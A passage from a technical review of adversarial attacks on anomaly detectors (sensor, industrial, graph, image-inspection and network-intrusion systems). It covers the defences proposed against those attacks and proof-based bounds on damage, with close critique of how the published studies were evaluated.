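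An attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the detector uses, because perturbations computed for one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used another. A white-box attack is realistic when the detector uses the autoencoder from the open model that generated the image, because the attacker has it too. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 90 slightly improved detection, but stronger compression cancelled the benefit.

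### A fall in F1 that came from false alarms

In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) ran FGSM and PGD against three detectors for sensor data. One was MSCRED, a network that reconstructs patterns in readings from many sensors. It had a precision of 100%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 89.0% on artificial data in which about 1.1% of time points were anomalous. PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.1 standard deviations reduced F1 to 49.2%.

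A plot of the scores shows that the attack pushed all of them above the threshold, which MSCRED had set on training data and the attack did not change. All the data, normal and anomalous, therefore raised alarms, so the attack did not evade detection.

This happened because the attack received the test inputs without their labels and increased the model's error on every one. In terms of the joint objective y · s(x + δ), it used y = +1 throughout. That is the right direction for normal inputs, but it makes anomalies easier to detect. Tariq and colleagues list both false positives and false negatives among the attacker's goals, but this attack could test only false positives.

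In the Gaussian example, normal scores are around 0, anomalies are around 3 and the threshold is 1.645. If an attack raises every score by 5, almost every normal input triggers an alarm. With 1% anomalies, F1 falls from 26.6% to 2.0%. Someone who saw only F1 might think the detector had stopped finding anomalies, but recall rises from 91.2% to 100%. AUROC stays at 98.3% despite the false alarms, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

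The paper's wording invites the wrong reading. It states that MSCRED "fails to detect all anomalies", and then that the detector classifies all normal data as anomalous. Its plot and appendix support the second statement. The published table fits neither the plot nor the text. If every time point raised an alarm, recall would be 100%, precision would be 1.1% and F1 would be

2 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) = 2.2%

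The table instead gives a recall of 50.0% and a precision of 48.5%. Averaging the two classes would explain the recall, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% on anomalies and 0% on normal data. But that detector's average precision would be about 0.6%, and a precision near 50% would fit a detector that flags almost nothing. Counts of true and false alarms would show whether the detector flagged everything or almost nothing.

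The second detector, MTAD-GAT, uses a graph neural network to forecast and reconstruct readings. On data from a Mars rover, PGD lowered its F1 from 95.0% to 68.7%. The paper's main text attributes the drop to many false positives, but an appendix describes fewer alarms and more false negatives on the same data. The F1 score is consistent with either account, because with 10.3% anomalies, an F1 of 68.7% could mean that the detector missed 48% of anomalies and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every anomaly and had a false-positive rate of about 10%.

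The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a Korean satellite. PGD multiplied its average prediction error by 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem, and kept the error above the threshold. The paper again describes this as a failure to predict anomalies, but concludes that an attacker could flood operators with false alarms. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper appeared.

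An evaluator can catch a misdirected attack by checking whether each score rose or fell. If the scores of anomalies rose, the attack didn't test evasion, regardless of how F1 changed.

PGD took 40 steps, each as long as the whole budget, which also limits what the study shows about false negatives. Steps this long matter little when an attack raises the error, but an attack that lowers it could easily overshoot.

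L2 attacks on MSCRED had almost no effect. Tariq and colleagues suggest this may be because they are harder to optimise, but a simpler possible explanation is that their budget was too small. An L∞ budget of 0.1 over 30 sensors and 100 time steps permits a change with an L2 length of up to about 5.5. If the L2 attacks also had a budget of 0.1, their largest possible change was about 1/55 as long.

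Transfer attacks also worked. Perturbations from a simpler autoencoder lowered MSCRED's F1 to 65.5%, and those from a substitute for CLMPPCA produced prediction errors that were 45% to 66% of their white-box values. These results suggest that an attacker can cause false alarms without the exact model, but they don't show whether an attacker can hide anomalies this way.

### When the attack changes the detector's expectations

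In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri report detection and false-alarm rates at a chosen threshold. They tested three neural networks that forecast a household's electricity use from the previous 60 readings. The anomalies were artificial increases in consumption, like those an attacker might cause by taking control of household appliances.

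The evaluators added between 1 and 100 kW to between 5% and 100% of the readings, which gave 2,000 combinations. These attacks used no gradients and were not limited to a small perturbation budget. The added load was itself the anomaly, so the test measures whether the detector notices manipulation, not whether a small further change can hide it. The study used PGD only as a training method.

The table gives averages over all the combinations for the undefended models, and then results for the group in which the added load was below 20 kW and affected more than 70% of readings. All figures are percentages.

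| Forecaster | Detection, all | False alarms, all | Detection, frequent and small | False alarms, frequent and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 55.3 | 48.4 | 28.4 | 85.1 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 51.4 | 44.1 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| CNN-LSTM (convolutional and recurrent) | 96.4 | 5.9 | 61.3 | 35.9 |

Flagging half of all readings at random would give 50% for both rates, so the first two models did little better than guessing overall. In the second group, the feedforward network did much worse than guessing.

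The false negatives and false positives have the same cause. Once attacked readings enter the forecaster's input, it starts to predict high consumption. The next attacked reading then matches the forecast and raises no alarm, while a normal reading falls far below the forecast and raises a false alarm. The feedforward network adapted most, forecasting up to 50 kW, and the CNN-LSTM adapted least, forecasting at most about 8 kW. A test that changed each reading in isolation would not show this effect.

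The anomaly score also depends on earlier errors:

sₜ = |forecast − observation| / average of all earlier errors

With a threshold of 0.92 and an average past error of 0.5 kW, an error above 0.46 kW raises an alarm. If attacks increase the average to 5 kW, the error has to exceed 4.6 kW at the same threshold, so the detector is ten times less sensitive.

This may explain why the CNN-LSTM's false-alarm rate under attack was only 5.9%. Madabhushi and Dewri set its threshold at the 80th percentile of its scores on validation data, so about 20% of normal readings should raise an alarm even without an attack. They chose that percentile after comparing detection and false-alarm rates, which an operator without labelled attacks couldn't do.

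### Limits on what industrial data can look like

Attacks on industrial data have to produce readings that the plant could plausibly send. Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, in *FEVA-ICS*, present a benchmark of 14 intrusion detectors, some supervised and some unsupervised, on data from two water systems. It covers both concealing attacks and flooding operators with false alarms, and places four main limits on the attacker:

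- The attacker can alter sensor readings but not the states of pumps, valves and other actuators.
- Each altered reading must stay within its sensor's valid range.
- The perturbation may change only gradually, with ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2τ for a chosen limit τ.
- A reading must have the same altered value wherever it appears.

The last limit matters because many detectors process overlapping time windows. A forecaster that uses the previous 60 readings receives each reading in 60 successive inputs. If PGD perturbs each input separately, it can give one reading 60 different values, which no real sensor could send. The measured damage may then be greater than any attacker could cause. Tariq and colleagues describe a separate perturbation for each test sample, so if their samples overlap, their results may have this problem.

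The benchmark's transferred FGSM and PGD attacks did less damage than an attack that queried the detector and kept related sensors consistent. Building realistic limits into the attack from the start didn't make it weak, which was also true on the loan records in *FraudBench*.

Ghosh and colleagues set the thresholds of several unsupervised detectors at the 75th, 80th or 85th percentile of the score. If the percentiles come from normal data, these detectors raise false alarms on 15% to 25% of normal inputs before any attack, so their miss rates are not comparable with those of a detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

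In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues attacked six classifiers of electric-vehicle charging records, using perturbations from a substitute network. These classifiers are supervised, but the results are a useful contrast with those for unsupervised detectors. The attack changed only continuous features, such as the energy used, and kept them within valid ranges. The table shows the percentage of anomalies that three of the classifiers caught under transferred PGD.

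| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 92.1 | 83.6 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| Random forest (trees) | 91.0 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 49.9 |
| Feedforward network | 92.7 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 61.8 |

Detection falls gradually as the budget grows, and about half of the anomalies still raise an alarm at the largest budget. Training on labelled anomalies may explain part of this, but so may the limits on the attacker, who did not have the real model and could not change all of the features, of which there were only six.

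The paper's attack success rates include anomalies that went undetected before the attack. For CatBoost, the rate is 7.9% at a budget of zero and 16.4% at a budget of 0.11, so the attack accounts for 8.5 percentage points.

### Accounts in a network

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, attacked their own detector for graphs, which are networks of linked items. In their Reddit data, the items are users, and the anomalies are those whom Reddit banned. In XBlock, the items are Ethereum wallets, and the anomalies are those used for phishing.

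The detector, CB-RBM, trains only on accounts presumed legitimate. It compares each account's features with the average features of its neighbours, and gives a high anomaly score when the neighbours' features do little to explain the account's. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of scores for held-out legitimate accounts, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

On both Reddit and XBlock, CB-RBM had an AUROC of at least 96% against four attacks that inserted accounts with random, fabricated or partly genuine neighbourhoods, without using the model's gradients. A separate white-box test ran 50 steps of PGD on real anomalies, changing both the account's features and the neighbourhood average. On Reddit, AUROC was 42% at an L∞ budget of 0.1 and 7% at 0.5. On XBlock, it was 90% at 0.01 and 66% at 0.5.

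The Reddit AUROCs of 96% and 42% under PGD come from different anomalies, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of PGD. CB-RBM mainly detects accounts whose neighbourhoods don't match them, and the inserted accounts were designed to have this mismatch. Real banned users often have neighbourhoods that match them well.

Bayram and Cordy also measured detection when anomalies kept their natural neighbourhoods. At the 5% threshold, the detector caught 66% of phishing wallets but only 11% of banned Reddit users. It therefore missed about 89% of the real Reddit anomalies without any perturbation, and a false-negative attack could raise that miss rate by at most 11 percentage points. The unperturbed miss rate is easy to overlook because the budget series starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

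Bayram and Cordy attribute Reddit's faster decline partly to its 73 features, compared with 38 for XBlock. But for a linear score with independent, equally weighted features, the extra features would strengthen the attack by a factor of only √(73/38), or about 1.4. The poor starting point probably matters more, as does the other reason they give, that CB-RBM relies on a closer match between users and their neighbours on Reddit.

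The white-box attacker can also do more than the attacker in the paper's main threat model, who controls a new account but not the existing accounts around it. A Reddit user in this dataset has 15 neighbours on average. With 15 neighbours, an attacker who controls only one would have to change that neighbour's feature by 1.5 to use a budget of 0.1 on the neighbourhood average.

The budget series gives only AUROC, but a detection rate can be estimated from a comparison of design choices on XBlock. The score in that comparison is the detection rate at the 5% threshold multiplied by the share of legitimate accounts that still raise no alarm after gradual changes in the data. The score was 0.950 for an attack that CB-RBM always catches, so the second factor is about 0.95. Under PGD the score was 0.326, which implies a detection rate of about 34%, roughly half the 66% for natural neighbourhoods.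 The comparison omits PGD's budget, so this estimate can't be matched to a point on the AUROC curve.

### Which results are comparable

| Study | Inputs changed | Budget | Main result (%) | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, toothbrushes | Both sides | L∞, 2/255 | AUROC from 85.3–100 to 0 | No |
| Demchenko and colleagues, AI-generated images | Fakes only | L∞, 1/255 to 10/255 | AUROC generally 50 or less by 4/255 | No |
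| Tariq and colleagues, MSCRED | All inputs, without labels | L∞, 0.1 standard deviations | F1 from 89.0 to 49.2 | Yes |
| Madabhushi and Dewri, feedforward network | Readings with added load | 1 to 100 kW, no gradients | Detection 55.3, false alarms 48.4 | Yes |
| Meskini and colleagues, CatBoost (supervised) | Continuous features, transfer attack | 0.11 | Detection from 92.1 to 83.6 | Yes |
| Bayram and Cordy, Reddit | Anomalies only | L∞, 0.1 | AUROC 42 | No |

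Most of the rows can't be ranked against each other. The two image studies use the same norm and units, but Cao and colleagues attack both classes of image, while Demchenko and colleagues attack only one. An AUROC of 0% for product inspectors and 50% for detectors of AI-generated images therefore isn't evidence that product inspectors are weaker.

The MSCRED and Reddit tests both use an L∞ budget of 0.1 on normalised features, but the MSCRED attack raises scores, while the Reddit attack lowers the scores of anomalies. One result is an F1 and the other an AUROC, and converting one to the other requires the individual scores.

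Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies, provided the attack suits every detector equally well. For example, PGD lowered MTAD-GAT's F1 more than FGSM did on all three datasets, with the same budget. On server data, F1 fell from 99.9% without an attack to 80.3% under FGSM and 66.5% under PGD.

None of the six studies reports both a false-negative rate from gradient attacks on anomalies and a false-positive rate from gradient attacks on normal inputs at the same frozen threshold. Madabhushi and Dewri come closest, but their attacks add large loads without using gradients. An operator would have to run that test on their own detector to learn how many anomalies a small, optimised perturbation could hide at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

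## Defences, and what happens when they are tested again

Adversarial training on normal data alone protects an anomaly detector against false alarms more easily than against missed anomalies. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome this limitation, but the best published results come mostly from tests by the people who designed the defences.

### Why attacked normal data aren't enough

With normal data alone, adversarial training aims to minimise

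the average over normal inputs x of max s(x + δ)

where the maximum covers every δ within the budget. This keeps attacked normal inputs from raising alarms. Preventing misses would take another term, one that keeps the minimum of s(a + δ) high for every anomaly a, but the designer has no anomalies to compute it from. Without that term, a detector that gave every input a score of 0 would be a perfect solution.

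Suppose a detector takes one reading, normal values lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. If the detector accepts exactly that range, an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing a reading of 0.9 outside it. Adversarial training widens the accepted range to between −1.5 and 1.5, so no attack on a normal reading succeeds. But an anomaly at 1.9 now needs a change of only 0.4 to pass, instead of 0.9. Only anomalies more than twice the budget away from normal data are still certain to be detected, and the training data don't show whether real anomalies are that far away.

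Lo and colleagues found this trade-off on MNIST. Cao and colleagues tried adversarial training on two product-inspection detectors with the BTAD photographs, attacking normal and defective images at 2/255. For CFA, which measures distances between image features, AUROC under attack rose from 15.2% to 26.4%, while clean AUROC fell from 94.3% to 88.4%. For FastFlow, which uses a normalizing flow, AUROC fell from 11.7% to 4.9% under attack and from 92.8% to 91.9% on clean images.

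### Restricting the autoencoder's code

Lo and colleagues' defence, PrincipaLS, combines adversarial training with a limit on what an autoencoder's internal code can express. Unlike a classifier, which needs detailed information about many classes, a detector only needs enough to rebuild normal data. If the decoder can produce only normal-looking images, it should still reconstruct an anomaly poorly under attack.

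For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the encoder outputs a 4 by 4 grid with a long list of numbers at each of its 16 positions. PrincipaLS then compresses this code with PCA in two stages:

1. It replaces the list at each position with a single number, which measures how far the list extends along one learned direction. This leaves 16 numbers.
2. It describes those 16 numbers as a combination of eight learned patterns, which leaves eight numbers.
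3. It reverses both stages to produce a code of the original size, which the decoder turns into an image.

The model learns the direction and the patterns during training and keeps them fixed afterwards, so an attacker can influence the reconstruction only through the eight numbers.

On MNIST, with both sides attacked, adding the first stage to adversarial training raised the AUROC from 35.7% to 56.6%, and adding both stages raised it to 70.6%. Keeping 64 directions instead of one reduced the AUROC under attack to 55.7%, because more of the perturbation got through. Keeping one pattern instead of eight reduced it to 54.9% and also cut the clean AUROC from 97.3% to 93.7%, because too little information about the digit remained.

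The defence does not reduce clean AUROC on MNIST, but it slows the detector by 13%. On the MVTec AD product photographs, it reduces clean AUROC from 66.7% to 63.8%.

Every step of PrincipaLS is differentiable, so ordinary PGD already attacks the whole defence. Lo and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks with extra terms aimed at the compression, and both did less damage than plain PGD. This is weak evidence of robustness, because optimising the extra terms leaves less of the perturbation budget for changing the anomaly score. Better evidence is that a transferred attack left an AUROC of 86.6% on MNIST, compared with 70.7% when the same attack was run directly on the detector. If the gradients were badly masked, the direct attack might have been the weaker one. Lo and colleagues attacked normal inputs and anomalies separately as well as together, but they reported only AUROC, so the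 error rates at a fixed threshold are unknown.

### Searching for a better code at test time

APAE (approximate projection autoencoder), by Goodge and colleagues, changes how the detector scores an input. It uses gradient descent to replace the encoder's code with one whose decoded output is closer to the input. It also weights the errors so that a few features can't dominate the score. On its own, the search lowers the reconstruction error, which should help the detector with attacked normal inputs but not obviously with anomalies.

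The search also makes the detector hard to differentiate, so plain PGD can fail even if the detector isn't robust. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested BPDA, which replaces the hard-to-compute gradient with an approximation. On MVTec AD, APAE had a clean AUROC of 64.7%. This fell to 29.9% under PGD and 30.0% under BPDA at an L∞ budget of 2/255, and to 61.2% under both at an L2 budget of 0.2. BPDA was no more effective than PGD, but both L∞ attacks pushed AUROC far below the 50% expected by chance.

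Several teams have tested PrincipaLS or APAE on MVTec AD. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, when both normal and defective images are attacked.

| Defence | Tested by | L∞ budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | Lo and colleagues | 2/255 | 63.8 | 24.3 |
| PrincipaLS | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 46.4 | 16.0 |
| PrincipaLS | *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* | 2/255 | 63.6 | 24.4 |
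| PrincipaLS | *PatchGuard* | 8/255 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| APAE | Lo and colleagues | 2/255 | 62.1 | 5.8 |
| APAE | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 64.7 | 29.9 |

One retest of PrincipaLS almost exactly matched the original results, but Cao and colleagues found a much lower AUROC even without an attack, perhaps because they used 256 by 256 pixel images instead of 32 by 32.

The APAE results are harder to explain. APAE did better in Cao and colleagues' test, even though the larger images there gave an L∞ attacker more pixels to change. The two teams trained separate models, which could account for the difference, but PGD and BPDA may also both have been far weaker than the worst-case attack in that test.

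Neither defence is useful for inspecting products. Under attack, both usually rank good products as more anomalous than defective ones. Without an attack, both perform far worse than the best undefended detectors, which exceed 99%. APAE also slows the detector by 78%.

### Purifying the image also erases the defect

DiffPure, a defence designed for classifiers, tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. It adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. A classifier can still recognise the object in the cleaned image. But a diffusion model that has learned what normal products look like may remove a small defect along with the perturbation, and an anomaly detector could then miss the defect.

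Cao and colleagues measured this by placing DiffPure in front of CFA. The number of steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, sets how much noise DiffPure adds. The table gives AUROC in percent for the toothbrush photographs in MVTec AD and the average over all 15 products, with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Purification steps | Toothbrush, clean | Toothbrush, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
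| None | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 32.2 | 93.2 | 22.7 |
| 25 | 95.0 | 47.8 | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 50.6 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| 100 | 74.7 | 34.2 | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| 200 | 47.5 | 9.4 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| 300 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 63.0 | 49.6 |

No setting works well. At 25 steps, the detector still finds most defective toothbrushes in clean images, but too much of the perturbation remains. At 200 steps, it can't distinguish good toothbrushes from defective ones even without an attack. The best average under attack, 53.2%, comes with a loss of about 20 points in clean AUROC.

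Cao and colleagues attribute this to a high rate of missed anomalies. In their example, purification removes a colour defect from a leather image, which supports that explanation, but they report only AUROC, not the miss rate.

The scores measured under attack may also be too high. Cao and colleagues describe the defences they compare with their own as deterministic, so they don't attack them with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. But one of those defences, DiffPure, adds random noise, so it needs to be tested with EOT too.

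### Making the repair part of the score

AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues' own defence, compares the image with its repaired version instead of passing the repaired version to another detector. If the diffusion model removes both a scratch and the perturbation, the scratch still shows up as a difference between the two images. The model therefore doesn't have to separate the defect from the perturbation. The score takes three steps:

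1. **Add noise.** The noisy image is xₖ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z, where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ sets how much of the image remains. AdvRAD uses the noise level of step 100 out of 1,000.
2. **Remove it.** A network trained on normal images estimates the noise as ẑ, which gives the repaired image x̃ = (xₖ − √(1 − ᾱ) · ẑ) / √ᾱ.
3. **Compare.** AdvRAD averages the squared differences between x and x̃ at four resolutions and smooths the result. It then subtracts the average difference for normal training images and takes the largest remaining deviation as the score.

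With the usual noise schedule, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is more than 20 times a perturbation budget of 2/255, so the noise easily masks the perturbation.

On MVTec AD, AdvRAD had an AUROC of 93.9% on clean images, about five points below CFA's, and 81.1% under PGD at 2/255. But on the ViSA photographs, its clean AUROC was 96.3%, higher than that of every undefended detector in the comparison.

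Results for some products were much weaker than the averages. For pills, AUROC fell from 94.4% to 39.0%, and for cables from 79.2% to 38.9%. On cables, DiffPure with 300 steps followed by CFA did better under attack, at 63.4%.

Using a diffusion model's reconstruction error as the score doesn't by itself make a detector robust. AnoDDPM, an earlier detector, does much the same as AdvRAD but with smoother, more structured noise. When Cao and colleagues gave it AdvRAD's one-step repair and scoring method, its AUROC was 84.0% on clean data and 23.1% under attack. They attribute the difference to the type of noise.

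AdvRAD has had better adaptive tests than most defences. Cao and colleagues ran an EOT attack on ViSA, where it did more damage than plain PGD, and BPDA on MVTec AD, where it did less. They don't report EOT results for MVTec AD, so the 81.1% there is probably too high. They always attacked normal and defective images together and gave no error rates at a fixed threshold. They also derived a certificate for AdvRAD.

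### Training on made-up anomalies

Another approach is to make up for the lack of anomalies in the training data by damaging normal images and training on them as anomalies. Adversarial training can then attack both the normal images and the artificial anomalies. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* does this with COBRA, which distorts each normal image in at least two ways, such as shuffling pieces of it, erasing an area, rotating it or adding heavy blur.

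Some distorted images still look normal, such as a good screw that has been rotated. COBRA therefore trains a separate network to recognise which distortion an image has undergone, and fits a probability model to that network's features for normal images. It keeps a distorted image only if the image is less likely under this model than about 95% of the normal training images, and otherwise distorts it again.

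COBRA then trains its main network to place two mildly altered copies of an image close together and to push each normal image away from its distorted version. Standard contrastive training also pushes normal images away from one another, which spreads out the normal data and narrows the gap to the anomalies. COBRA reduces this problem by giving extra weight to pairs of one normal and one distorted image. At test time, an image gets a high anomaly score when it has no close match among the normal training images.

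Much of COBRA's result depends on its synthetic anomalies. The next table shows the results with other types in their place. Each cell gives AUROC in percent, first on clean data and then under attack, with an attack budget of 2/255 for MVTec AD and 4/255 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Made-up anomalies | MVTec AD | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6; 10.8 | 82.4; 71.7 |
| Rotated images | 61.4; 12.9 | 89.5; 82.6 |
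| Images with pasted pieces | 86.2; 70.8 | 86.3; 78.5 |
| COBRA's mixture | 89.1; 75.1 | 93.1; 89.6 |

On MVTec AD, where most anomalies are small defects, making artificial anomalies by pasting pieces into images helps greatly, while making them by rotation hardly helps. On Fashion-MNIST, where the anomalies are other types of clothing, rotation helps more than pasting. The protection therefore depends on how closely the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones, which nobody can check for a fault that hasn't happened yet. The Fashion-MNIST results also show that training without anomalies can work reasonably well when the distance between real anomalies and normal data is large compared with the attack budget.

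Adversarial training lowers COBRA's clean AUROC on MVTec AD by about six points, from 95.2%. Training also takes about ten times as long, 95 hours instead of 9. The protection weakens quickly as the attack budget grows, and at 8/255 the attacked AUROC on MVTec AD is 34.2%.

The PGD attack targeted COBRA's real score, and an automated attack called A3 did barely more damage, leaving an AUROC of 74.8% on MVTec AD. But COBRA's AUROC on MNIST rises under attack, which is suspicious, and almost all of the rise comes from one digit. When the digit 1 is the normal class, AUROC is 39.9% without an attack and 99.3% with one. Capping each digit's AUROC under attack at its value without an attack would lower the average under attack from 96.4% to 90.4%.

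The false-positive rate at 95% detection also rises under attack, from 18.5% to 36.8% on MVTec AD, but that measure doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

### An attack that may raise the wrong patches

PatchGuard makes smaller and more precise changes than COBRA so that it can also learn where defects are. It uses a pretrained network to find the product in an image, then distorts a rotated rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. Since the position of the distortion is known, the training data include an exact map of each artificial defect.

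*PatchGuard* uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates each one to the others. The network scores each of 256 patches, and the image's score is the average of the five highest. It is trained on adversarially altered versions of both normal and distorted images, with an extra term in the objective that encourages each patch to draw on information from many others. The paper argues that this makes it harder for a small change to control the result.

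On MVTec AD, PatchGuard had an AUROC of 88.1% on clean images and 71.1% under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. Without the extra term, AUROC under attack was 60.7%. Replacing the transformer with a convolutional network left clean AUROC unchanged but reduced AUROC under attack to 27.6%. Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 6.6 points.

Combining artificial anomalies with adversarial training doesn't guarantee such results. GLASS, an earlier detector that also generates artificial defects, reached only 26.7% under attack after adversarial training in the same study, and its clean AUROC fell from 99.9% to 84.2%. GLASS was adapted for the PatchGuard study, so someone who specialised in it might have done better.

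The attack used to test PatchGuard may have been too weak on defective images. The paper's main formula lowers the score of such an image, but an appendix describes an attack that lowers the scores of the patches showing the defect and raises all the others, which can keep the image's score high. Suppose an image's score is its highest patch score, and five defective patches score 0.9 while the other 251 score 0.1. An attack that only hides the defect might lower the five to 0.2, giving the image a score of 0.2. If the attack also raises the normal patches to 0.6, the image scores 0.6 and still triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

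Some results are consistent with this problem. AUROC rises under attack from 71.8% to 79.6% for capsules and from 55.4% to 56.6% for screws. The appendix states that PatchGuard withstands the more suitable attack, which leaves the normal patches of a defective image alone, but gives no figures. An evaluator should run that attack against the average of the five highest patch scores. The published tests also attack normal and defective images together and report AUROC, so they don't show how many defects would go undetected at a fixed threshold.

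On MVTec AD, with an attack budget of 2/255, AUROC under attack is 81.1% for AdvRAD, 75.1% for COBRA and 80.3% for a version of PatchGuard trained for that budget. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each team ran its own attack and each attack has a known gap. *PatchGuard* doesn't retest AdvRAD or COBRA, although three of its five authors also worked on COBRA.

### Choosing which patients to learn from

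Some defences use an anomaly detector to protect another model by flagging inputs that an attacker has manipulated to fool that model. Detecting these inputs is a different task from withstanding an attack on the detector's own score.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study detectors that screen medical readings before they reach a neural network, such as one that predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose. Readings vary greatly between patients. In data from 12 people with diabetes, one statistical test flagged 12% of readings as outliers on average, but 19% for the patient with the most irregular readings. A detector trained on all patients may treat such a wide range of readings as normal that manipulated ones fall within it.

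ROAST simulates attacks on each patient's data and records how much they affect the prediction. It splits the patients into two groups by this effect, then trains the detector only on the less vulnerable group. To stop the detector from becoming too strict, it also adds attacked readings from that group to the training data, which widens the range the detector accepts.

Compared with training on all patients, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% for attacks that don't use gradients and 3.93% for attacks that do. It also used 72% to 93% less training data, depending on the dataset. Precision fell only for a nearest-neighbour detector.

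In these tests, the attacker doesn't know about the anomaly detector and uses gradients only from the prediction network, so even the white-box results don't show whether ROAST would withstand an attack on the detector's score. Widening the accepted range with attacked readings could help an attacker who knew about the detector.

Elnawawy and colleagues measure recall and precision, which together reflect false negatives and false positives, but precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set. An operator would also need the false-alarm rate for the patients whose data ROAST left out, because their unusual but genuine readings are the most likely to raise alarms.

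### Detecting manipulated network traffic

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) proposes two add-on detectors for PANDA, a published attack that lowers the anomaly score of malicious traffic. PANDA represents 235 network packets as an image with one packet per row and uses gradients to change only the bits that encode the time between packets.

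One add-on, RLD, calculates the share of an autoencoder's reconstruction error that falls in the timing bits and raises an alarm if that share is at least 16%. The other, FPC, trains a small autoencoder on normal timing bits and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new timing bits badly.

On average, both defences seem almost perfect. RLD caught 99.7% of 39,058 manipulated windows of traffic and flagged two of 39,058 clean ones. FPC caught 98.6% of 1,342 manipulated windows and flagged one clean window. But on one smart light bulb, RLD caught only 28% of manipulated port scans and 24% of manipulated service scans. It missed only 111 manipulated windows in total, so those two cases can have contributed at most about 150 windows, too few to lower the average noticeably.

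Unlike the image studies, this one reports both error rates at a fixed threshold. However, the clean windows appear to include unmanipulated malicious traffic, so the two false positives don't give the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic alone.

The manipulated traffic is also unrealistic. The attack has a budget of 0.5 on bits that are either 0 or 1, so it can produce values such as 0.5, which no packet can carry. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested RLD directly on these images, so it mostly caught manipulations that nobody could send. FPC caught manipulations in traffic they had saved as real packets, but rounding the times during saving had already removed most of the attack's effect. The original intrusion detector's score had returned almost to its value for unmodified malicious traffic.

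Both add-ons monitor the timing bits because PANDA changes them, and the attacker in the tests doesn't know about either add-on. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields might avoid detection. An adaptive test would optimise the attack against the original detector and the add-on together, convert the result to valid packets, and count only the malicious traffic that still works and gets past both.

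## Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate proves that no change within the attacker's budget can move a score or an error rate beyond a stated amount. It therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound. Suppose PGD hides 30% of a detector's anomalies, and a certificate proves that 45% of them stay detected under any change within the budget. The worst-case miss rate is then between 30% and 55%, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range. If an attack within the budget hid 60%, the proof or the code would contain an error.

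### A bound on the score

The simplest certificates rely on Lipschitz continuity. A function is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. TCCM, the detector that Li and colleagues tested on artificial clusters, has the score s(x) = ‖f(x) + x‖₂, where the network f learns to output −x for normal inputs. If f is L-Lipschitz, then

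|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ (L + 1)‖δ‖₂

The proof has two steps. Write g(x) = f(x) + x, so that the score is the length of g(x).

1. By the triangle inequality, ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) + δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂ = (L + 1)‖δ‖₂.
2. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of their difference, so the score changes by no more than g does.

Suppose L + 1 is 5, the threshold is 3 and an anomaly scores 8. The attacker has to lower the score by 5, which takes a change with an L2 length of at least 5/5 = 1.0. The anomaly therefore has a certified L2 radius of 1.0, meaning no shorter change can hide it.

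The same rule works for any score with a known Lipschitz constant. *EcoDefender* (2025), which describes a detector for connected-device traffic, uses it to define a safety margin, then measures robustness in practice by perturbing the traffic.

The bound for TCCM can be very loose. Step 1 allows for the worst case, in which f(x + δ) − f(x) points in the same direction as δ. But where the network has learned to output exactly −x, f(x + δ) − f(x) cancels δ and the score doesn't change, yet the bound still allows a change of 2‖δ‖₂ because the function −x has L = 1. Bounding g directly, instead of f and x separately, would give a tighter bound here.

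### From scores to error rates

Write K for the score's Lipschitz constant, which is L + 1 for TCCM. At a frozen threshold τ and an L2 budget ε:

- The false-negative rate under attack is at most the share of anomalies with s(x) ≤ τ + Kε.
- The false-positive rate under attack is at most the share of normal inputs with s(x) > τ − Kε.

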